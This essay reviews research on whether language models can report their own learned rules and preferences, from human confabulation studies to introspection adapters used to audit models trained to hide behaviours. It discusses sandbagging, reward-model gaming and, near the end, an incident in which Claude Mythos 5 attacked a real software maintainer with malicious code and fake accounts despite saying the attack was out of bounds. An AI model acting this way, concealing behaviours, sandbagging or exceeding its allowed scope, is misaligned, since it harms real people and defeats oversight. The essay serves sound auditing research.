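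Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Using the risk direction in the code experiment produced correct self-descriptions only about 20% of the time, and using the code direction in the risk experiment produced them about 10% of the time. The researchers found no general direction for self-awareness that would let a model describe whatever it had learned.

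### Which explanation fits?

The absence of a stored sentence cannot explain why one copy of Qwen3 32B reported badly and the other reported well, because both had learned from choices alone and stored what they learned as numerical weights. Dienes's account explains why a network does not automatically have a statement of its rule, but a language model can sometimes produce one from the same sort of knowledge.

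The early copy seems to have had too little access to what it had learned, and the experiments on Qwen3 14B are good evidence that access depends partly on which layers store the learned information. A lack of suitable words does not explain the difference, because the question named the attributes and the models with inaccurate reports nearly always answered in the right format. Nothing in the training gave these models a reason to hide their preferences.

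However, if a model stores a preference too late to report it, its reports should be unrelated to its choices. The reports from the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights were instead consistently reversed. Because the preferences were random, some information about them must have reached the reports. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model may hold one representation of a preference in its early layers, which supports accurate reports, and another in its later layers, which does not. This does not explain why the reports were reversed.

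Dai and colleagues' method could test the explanation more directly. A researcher could take a model that chooses well but reports badly, copy the activations that carry the preference from a late layer into an earlier one, and ask the model to report its preference again. If the report became accurate, the original report probably failed because of which layer held the preference. Atkinson and colleagues did not try this.

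For risk and insecure code, a push towards a familiar concept is a simpler explanation, so different kinds of self-report may depend on different mechanisms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept such as "bread" into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Even within this single task, noticing the concept and naming it depended on largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

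## Do self-explanations report on the self or repeat a general theory?

People can explain a choice by recalling how they made it, or by thinking about why anyone would make it. Both can lead to the same explanation, which may be correct either way. In the 1970s psychologists began to tell the two apart by checking whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders can. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with language models.

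In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

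In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

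Some of these explanations may have been true. If 10% of students name Tide without having memorised the word pair and 20% do so after memorising it, about half of those who named Tide after memorising the pair would have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the words influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

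### Observers who only read about the situation

Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. People asked why they enjoyed a party might think about why parties are usually enjoyable and answer that they liked the guests. This would explain why people confabulate so fluently and why their explanations are often right. It also predicts that someone who was never in the situation would give the same explanation.

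Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured the actual effects by comparing the average ratings of readers who received a detail with those of readers who did not. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

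| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' answers | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose answers correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other three ratings, neither group was accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories. They proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence only if they describe it more accurately than observers do.

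That is a sensible standard, but this experiment was a limited test of it. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each detail. Averages also hide what individuals know about themselves. If one reader knows that she likes clumsy people and another knows that she dislikes them, their reports cancel out in the average. This does not explain why the average reports about liking were wrong, but if the actual effects on liking were small, chance differences between the groups of readers could have lowered the correlation even if the reports were accurate.

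### Asking about things people never noticed

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's accuracy depends on what the experimenter asks for. They argued that people can report information while they are attending to it, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. People who are later asked about something they never attended to have to infer the answer. The shoppers were comparing stockings and had no reason to think about where each pair lay on the table.

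Vague questions also produce weak evidence. If we ask people whether they broke a problem into smaller steps, they can say yes without remembering anything. Their report is stronger evidence of memory when they describe particular steps that fit the other evidence of how they solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon add that people notice fewer intermediate steps as a task becomes automatic. This would explain why native speakers have little to report about choosing between "is" and "are".

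A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report comparing the pairs of stockings and finding the last one best, without knowing that its position made it seem better. This defends introspection against the stocking experiment, but the shopper's report would not help anyone predict their next choice, because it leaves out the effect of position.

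### People who know how they weigh options

More recent experiments suggest that people can report much of how they make a choice when they are attending to the relevant information. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between homes to rent and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute, such as size or location. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. In two studies, the reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. In a third, about films, the correlation was 0.57.

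The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

Morris and colleagues then showed each of several hundred observers one participant's choices and asked them to work out the weights. They paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate about themselves, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This was a harder test than the job applicant study, in which observers had only general descriptions to go on. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the participants were aware of how they had chosen.

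The participants may have drawn on what they already knew about themselves. Someone who lives in Manhattan might know that they will accept a small home to get a good location, without having noticed how they made their choices in the experiment. Observers with similar backgrounds to the participants did no better than other observers, so the participants probably weren't relying only on knowledge about people of a certain age or place. They could still have been relying on knowledge of their own habits.

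These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. The attributes of a home are obvious things to consider when choosing one, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People were also less accurate about how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which mental shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with 17% for guessing.

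### Asking a model about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what language models predict about themselves with what they predict about AI systems in general. They tested nine models from six companies, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 configurations. Nine evaluations measured behaviours such as lying under pressure, discriminating between demographic groups and breaking a company's rules.

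One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user insists that a different answer is right. This rate varies by exam subject, so the researchers asked each model to predict its own rate for each of 23 subjects, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A high correlation means that the model can predict in which subjects it gives in most often.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. After it saw the exact questions, its predictions varied and had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

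The researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well three kinds of answer predicted a model's behaviour, averaged over the models and evaluations.

| Information in the question | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
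| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the models saw the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The difference could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for asking about the model itself.

The figure of 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their random errors. The average could therefore beat a model's own answers even if no other model knew as much about it. Comparing models one at a time is fairer. A model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's, so they matched its own behaviour only slightly better.

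The models also tended to describe themselves in similar ways. In a preliminary analysis of the smaller models' answers about discrimination, their self-reports correlated 0.74 with one another but only 0.35 with their own behaviour. Nisbett and Bellows found a similar pattern among their readers and observers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, as people may learn from their culture what usually causes what.

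Given a description of the situation, larger models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones, although the confidence interval (-0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out a modest improvement. The evaluations in which models act over many steps were also a harder test of self-knowledge, because even the "exact items" showed a model only the start of the interaction.

### How much is there to know about one model?

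If all models behaved identically, a model with perfect self-knowledge would do no better than one with a perfect theory of AI. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model, using the formula 1 - (*r*/*c*)².

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Each rate comes from a limited number of trials, such as 20 questions per subject, so even a perfect prediction of the true rates would not match the measured rates exactly.

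Suppose that *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67, which estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the model's rates. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so the other models account for 0.67², or about 0.44, and the remaining 0.56 is specific to this model. Ignoring the noise would give 1 - 0.6², or 0.64, which counts some random error as specific to this model.

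The estimates range from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers. A model's failure to do better than the general theory therefore means little on the exam questions but much more on the airline task.

On the airline task, models that had seen the test items predicted their own behavior a little better when asked about themselves (a correlation of 0.11) than when asked about AI agents in general (-0.09). The same was true of how often they passed a customer on to human staff (0.22 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The test had only seven airline conditions, so any of these correlations could easily be off by a lot.

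Blandfort and Pawar treat the formula as an upper limit on what a model could know about itself. A model may have a stable habit that other models do not share and still be unable to report it. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Adding a closely related model would probably raise *r* and lower the specific share, even though the original model had not changed.

A model's answers contained some information that the other models' behaviour did not. After the researchers accounted for that behaviour, models' predictions from the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with their own behaviour. Some of this may be self-knowledge. It may also come from reading the test items well, which could help a model predict things about AI systems that could not be learned from this group of models.

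### Flattering answers

Models consistently made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations that measured harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when working from a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

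Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general when direct measurement is impossible, because the answers are less biased. Across all nine evaluations, models working from a description underestimated their own rates by an average of 19 points, and by 7 when asked about AI agents in general. But the individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by an average of 25 points when the question was about the model itself and 27 when it was about agents in general.

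Models' more flattering predictions about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. In one evaluation, models could raise their score by choosing an answer they believed was wrong. Their predictions for themselves were on average 2 points too low, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. So although asking about AI agents in general corrects a tendency to understate harm, it can also lead models to overstate it badly.

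### A questionnaire for 25 models

A model could know that it is more cautious than other models without knowing much about when it is cautious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, which may ask about the wrong traits.

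Each model answered 300 items 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped many of the items into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same traits.

The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they were not just noise. Self-reports matched the human ratings best on verbosity (0.40) and worst on guardedness (-0.14), although guardedness was the trait people rated most reliably of the five. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

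This design has an advantage over correlating one model's predictions with its behaviour in different situations. A general description of an AI assistant, identical for every model, could still predict many of the situations in which models misbehave, but not which of the 25 models is the most cautious. A high correlation here would therefore have been good evidence that models have information specific to themselves, though they could have learned it from text about themselves instead of by introspection.

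Each model gave nearly the same profile of itself every time, and the profiles differed from one model to another. General theories of AI therefore cannot fully explain the self-descriptions. Something else made them distinctive, though it had little to do with how the models behaved. The wording of the questions also mattered. Some questions asked directly about a tendency and others asked what the model would do in a particular scenario, and the two kinds ranked the models in unrelated orders.

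With only 25 models, the results for individual traits are uncertain. The best result, for verbosity, has a confidence interval from -0.18 to 0.70, so it could be chance. The human raters saw about 12 responses from each model, all to the same 20 requests, so a model's self-description might fit its behaviour better over a wider range of conversations. The average over all five traits is more certain, and the upper limit of its confidence interval is 0.18, which makes a moderate overall match unlikely.

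### Models that predict themselves better than others can

*Looking Inward* reported that, after training, models can predict their own behaviour better than outside observers can. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on new kinds of prompts. They asked about features of short answers the model would give, such as the second letter of the next word in a sentence or whether the next number in a sequence would be even. The model had to reply without first writing out the word or number.

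They also trained other models to predict the first one, using the same number of examples of its behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model predicted it, so a difference in capability alone cannot explain the gap. More examples did not close it either. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

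In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Song and colleagues point out that one model may predict itself better than another can only because the two models differ. If Llama tends to continue a sentence in an unusual way, that tendency is already in its weights, whereas GPT-4o has to learn it from examples. If GPT-4o failed to learn it, that would not show that Llama has any general ability to examine itself.

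*Looking Inward* suggests that models might succeed by self-simulation. If a model is asked to predict the second letter of the word it would use to complete a sentence about a mountain, it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. For example, when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common name. Self-simulation would also make the successful reports grounded, since the same computation would produce both the answer and the prediction.

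Blandfort and Pawar found a possible trace of the same process in untrained models. When they showed a model exam questions and asked how a different, named model would do, its predictions fitted its own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The model may have started answering the exam questions as it read them, regardless of which model it was asked about. This result was preliminary, and a related advantage on the exam questions largely disappeared in the final test.

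The two studies have consistent results where they overlap most. *Looking Inward* also trained models to predict whether they would change their answers under pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

A model that can predict its next word would still have to simulate many cases and work out what they have in common before it could state a rule for how it generally behaves. Blandfort and Pawar argue that stating such a rule is a different kind of task from predicting one answer, because no single computation in the model represents how often it does something across many situations. That may be too pessimistic, since models trained only on a character's choices have learned to report the preferences behind those choices fairly accurately.

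## Can models be trained to report the rules they follow?

When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preferences, they told the models which attributes to rate. People who want to find out what an unfamiliar model has learned usually don't know what to ask about. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to answer open questions, such as whether they do anything unusual.

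Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with a narrow version of this task in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of these copies so that each copy named its topic when asked. On 100 new copies, answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. But this adapter did not help copies fine-tuned on news stories to name the headline behind those stories.

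### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, training each to show a chosen behaviour. One copy added errors when asked to fix spelling, another always picked the cheapest home, and another played down the risk of fire. For most behaviours, they instructed a model to behave that way, checked its answers and trained the copy on them. They used nearly 600 copies for each of their main adapters.

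Next, they trained a single introspection adapter, which they attached to one copy after another. At each step, they asked several copies general questions about their behaviour and calculated the probability each copy assigned to the correct description of itself. They then adjusted the shared adapter to make those descriptions more probable, leaving the copies unchanged. Many copies get the same questions and all share the same adapter, so they can give different correct answers only if the adapter uses the differences between their weights.

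Finally, the researchers attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model it has never been attached to and ask that model similar questions. The new model must be built on the same original model as the earlier ones.

An adapter trained this way often produces plausible descriptions of behaviours that a model doesn't have. To discourage this, Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage, using the tenth of the behaviours that they had kept out of the first. The copies described themselves with the adapter attached, and another model scored each description for accuracy from 1 to 10. The researchers paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with worse ones, including descriptions of unrelated behaviours, and trained the adapter to favour the better one in each pair. This made correct reports more common. But the better description always named some behaviour, so the adapter was never trained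 to say that there was nothing to report.

### Models trained to hide what they do

In the main test, an AI agent investigated 56 models from the AuditBench collection. Each model had one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and its developers had trained it not to admit this. The agent questioned a model, with or without extra tools, and made ten guesses about what it had been trained to do. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internal activity.

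When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. That standard is easy to meet because each model answered many questions, and an auditor who didn't know the truth couldn't tell which answer to believe. The 59% figure better measures the adapter's usefulness, and it is modestly higher than the next-best tool's result.

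The marking of the direct answers was also lenient. If a model gave very long answers, a report of "issues with response length" counted as correct, although this doesn't specify whether the answers are too long or too short. Such a report could help an auditor decide what to investigate, but it would be a poor way to predict what the model will do.

More specific questions helped, as they did with people who had learned artificial grammars. When Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter partly on yes/no questions, models were right more than 90% of the time about whether they had a particular behaviour.

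A harder case was a model with 52 trained habits, all of which served to get high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, although the adapter had mostly learned to report one behaviour per model. The model never reported that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter may have been unable to make it report this aim, or the model may have learned the habits without any single aim behind them. However, one of the 16 was a habit nobody had trained directly, which suggests that the model had learned something more general.

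### How much should we believe a confession?

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training examples. They measured false alarms for one behaviour, sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute provided two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which had other bad behaviours but did not sandbag.

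Suppose that 5% of models sandbag and we take one response from each of 1,000 models.

| | Models that sandbag | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 50 | 950 |
| Responses claiming sandbagging | 16.5 | 150.1 |

Of about 167 claims, 16.5 are true, or about 10%. A single claim therefore raises the probability that the model sandbags from 5% to 10%, but the claim is still probably false.

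Asking more questions should help. Over 100 responses, we would expect a sandbagging model to claim sandbagging about 33 times and another model about 16 times. These counts would rarely be confused if all the models that aren't sandbagging made false claims at the same rate, but some may make many more than others. If one in ten of them claimed sandbagging as often as the real sandbaggers do, 95 of them would have the same high counts as the 50 sandbaggers, and a model with a high count would have only about a one in three chance of being a sandbagger.

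Shenoy and colleagues could not rule this out, because they had only two sandbagging models and no harmless ones for comparison. The models also got the details wrong. They typically said they would answer questions on a certain subject badly unless the prompt included a password, which was how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set behaved. The adapter may have been reacting to some other feature the models shared with those examples, such as their style of answering.

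Models with certain harmful behaviours reported them less often when the researchers added copies with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, to the training examples. The average rate fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. An adapter trained on more harmless models might raise fewer false alarms, but it might also miss more harmful behaviours.

### Two follow-ups

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its English answers, but on none for a model that switched to French entirely. When they fine-tuned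 the French-phrase model again with different settings, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

Their own method trains a new adapter for each model on that model's fine-tuning data. They compare the model's activations on this data with its activations on ordinary prompts, and treat the average difference as the direction for the behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. With this training alone, a model may start answering in French instead of saying that it does so. The training therefore also keeps the model's activations close to those associated with describing a behaviour in English.

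This method succeeded on an average of 66% of the questions across the eight models, compared with 39% for the original adapter. Invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of all answers. The method requires the fine-tuning data. An auditor could simply read that data, but a model can learn something more general than its data suggests. One model, trained only to answer trivia questions wrongly, described a general tendency to say things that are not true. An AI judge counted 420 of its 500 answers as general descriptions, although independent raters agreed with only about 30% of such verdicts.

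Kutsyk and Zieliński also trained adapters for five saved copies of the model that switched to French. At most 8% of the questions succeeded with copies saved before the model had properly learned to switch, and more than half succeeded with later copies. Since all five copies were trained on the same data, the reports seem to depend on what a model has learned, not just on what the data contains.

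Neither kind of adapter reliably reveals when a behaviour occurs. A model that switches to French after a code word might correctly report the switch but say that a Spanish greeting triggers it. Anyone relying on that report would wrongly predict when the model will switch.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied changes from fine-tuning that may have been unintended. They downloaded 213 published adapters for Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B and measured how each one changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. They then trained introspection adapters so that the models would report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. In their modified version, the introspection adapter receives the original model's output and the change made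 by fine-tuning as separate inputs.

They also trained an outside classifier to predict the change from the model's internal activity as it read the question. The table shows how often each method was right, first for Qwen3 and then for Gemma 3.

| What was new in the test | Always giving the commonest answer | Outside classifier | Standard adapter | Modified adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 65%, 54% | 66%, 51% | 72%, 53% | 73%, 61% |
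| Categories | 44%, 45% | 65%, 65% | 62%, 61% | 67%, 61% |
| Both | 48%, 51% | 45%, 47% | 47%, 44% | 56%, 52% |

When both the models and the categories were new, the modified adapter was better than always giving the most common answer by 8 percentage points for Qwen3 and 1 point for Gemma 3. The adapters were more useful for writing reports of how a model had changed, which a classifier can't do. In every comparison, their reports were better than those of models without an adapter.

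### Testing a description by using it

Most of these studies rely on a judge to decide whether a description matches a known behaviour. Researchers can also check a description by giving it to a model as an instruction and seeing whether the model produces the behaviour, much as Mathews's untrained partners sorted letter strings by following other people's instructions.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with invented words. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They paired these requests with answers of a certain kind, such as very short or flattering ones, and adjusted only the new word's embedding until the model gave similar answers. Hewitt, Geirhos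 and Kim (2025) had proposed this method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and pointed out that the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked the model what the new word meant, although they had never trained it on a definition. For a word that produced wrong answers, the model described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, turned the answers to twelve such questions into one instruction, and the researchers used it in place of the new word in their requests. They also tried replacing the new word with single words the model had listed as synonyms.

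The table shows how far each method moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Trained behaviour | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
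| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

By this measure, the descriptions captured most of the words' effect. The clearest gap between using a word and describing it was for the frequent use of "like", where the description worked only 32% as well as the word. Even that figure may overstate how well the description worked. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its answers, which it could have done without Gemma's description.

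A description can also pass this test without meaning anything useful to a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4. Conversely, "detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's responses slightly shorter. An auditor would want a description that works as an instruction and also lets a person predict what the model will do.

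### Did the models already know?

An introspection adapter might help a model express something it could already access, or training might build a new device for reading the model's weights that happens to write in the first person. Goel and colleagues describe their method both ways, as making a model "self-describing" and as teaching an adapter to translate weights into descriptions.

Shenoy and colleagues think that their adapters bring out an ability the models already have. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3 14B, where replacing the adapter with one fixed list of numbers, added to the activations at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The list was the same for every copy of the model, so it could not contain information about any particular copy's behaviour, and it was far too simple to work as a translator. The model must therefore already have contained most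 of what was needed to describe the behaviour.

They also looked inside a model that added safety warnings to its sentences. When they asked it about itself without the small adapter, they could detect words related to safety warnings in its middle layers, but this signal faded before the last layers. With the adapter, the signal lasted to the end and the model reported the behaviour. This is only one example, but it fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that a model's reports depend on where it stores what it has learned.

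Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained only the embedding of each invented word, so Gemma's ability to describe the word must also have come from the original model. But most of the behaviours were simple and had familiar names, so this may not extend to a rule that people have no word for.

However, a model can contain information that it can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1%). By the end of this training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Like that classifier, an introspection adapter could be extracting information from the model's activations that the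 model itself can't report, and Yoshida and colleagues' classifier was often about as accurate as their adapters.

The adapters' failures also suggest that they partly learn to read particular kinds of fine-tuning, since different settings for the same behaviour cut the success rate from 100% to 10%. Some reports may also start only from a sign that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that two models which could report tampering with their activations often gave the same report when someone had tampered only with the prompt. An adapter might similarly detect that fine-tuning has made a model unusual and fill in the details from its training examples.

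Training can still produce reports that follow a model's own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answers to multiple-choice questions with a hint would change without the hint. The explanations it was trained on described its behaviour before this training, which then changed that behaviour somewhat. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had not been trained on explanations of that behaviour.

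This happened only when Guo and colleagues also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour. With this constraint, copying activations from one question to another tended to change the answer and the explanation together. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 across different parts of the model, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the constraint. The explanations therefore seem to reuse much of the process that produces the answers, although they concern single answers and not general rules.

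Introspection adapters probably do some of both. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size that Shenoy and colleagues tested reported their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, so whatever access they had was of little use. Researchers could test whether a model has any advantage in describing itself by training a separate model, on the same examples, to describe the first one's behaviour from its activations. On AuditBench, an outside model trained to put activations into words scored 44%, and the introspection adapter scored 15 percentage points higher. But the two were trained differently, so the comparison does not show that the advantage came from self-knowledge.

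## What does the gap mean for alignment methods that rely on a model's own account?

Several alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems act as their developers intend, depend on what a model writes about itself. An auditor may ask a model what it values. A developer may train it to admit when it has broken a rule, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. These methods need different kinds of report, so a model's inability to state its rules undermines some of them much more than others.

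### Asking a model about its values

An auditor who asks a model what it values needs an answer that predicts what the model will do in cases the auditor hasn't tried. That means asking an open-ended question about a general rule, which people and models both answer badly. If the model answered "I don't know", the auditor would at least know to look elsewhere. But models tend to describe themselves much as they describe AI assistants in general, and the auditor may accept that description because it sounds plausible.

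Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, such as favouring its developer's products. Models without the flaw say they value honesty 98% of the time, and flawed models that can't report the flaw say they value honesty 95% of the time. An auditor who hears this answer should lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.7%. The answer is almost no use as evidence, even if every model gives it sincerely. Auditors can learn more by asking questions that different models would answer differently, and then checking the answers against behaviour.

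### Right answer, wrong action

A model can also give an auditor the correct answer and then act against it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

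In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs, and in others stopped it at the same point and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

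After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 stated a rule it didn't follow, like the three-year-olds with the sorting cards and unlike native speakers, who follow rules they can't state. Anyone who had only questioned the model would have expected it to hold back.

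Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the gap was clear in just three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real. Asking about harm may also prompt a judgement that the model hadn't made while working. In the runs where models attacked, they considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

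Järviniemi and colleagues also think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that didn't support this. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the maintainer being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer really was human, so a model arguing that the maintainer was human had less need of bad reasons. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence.

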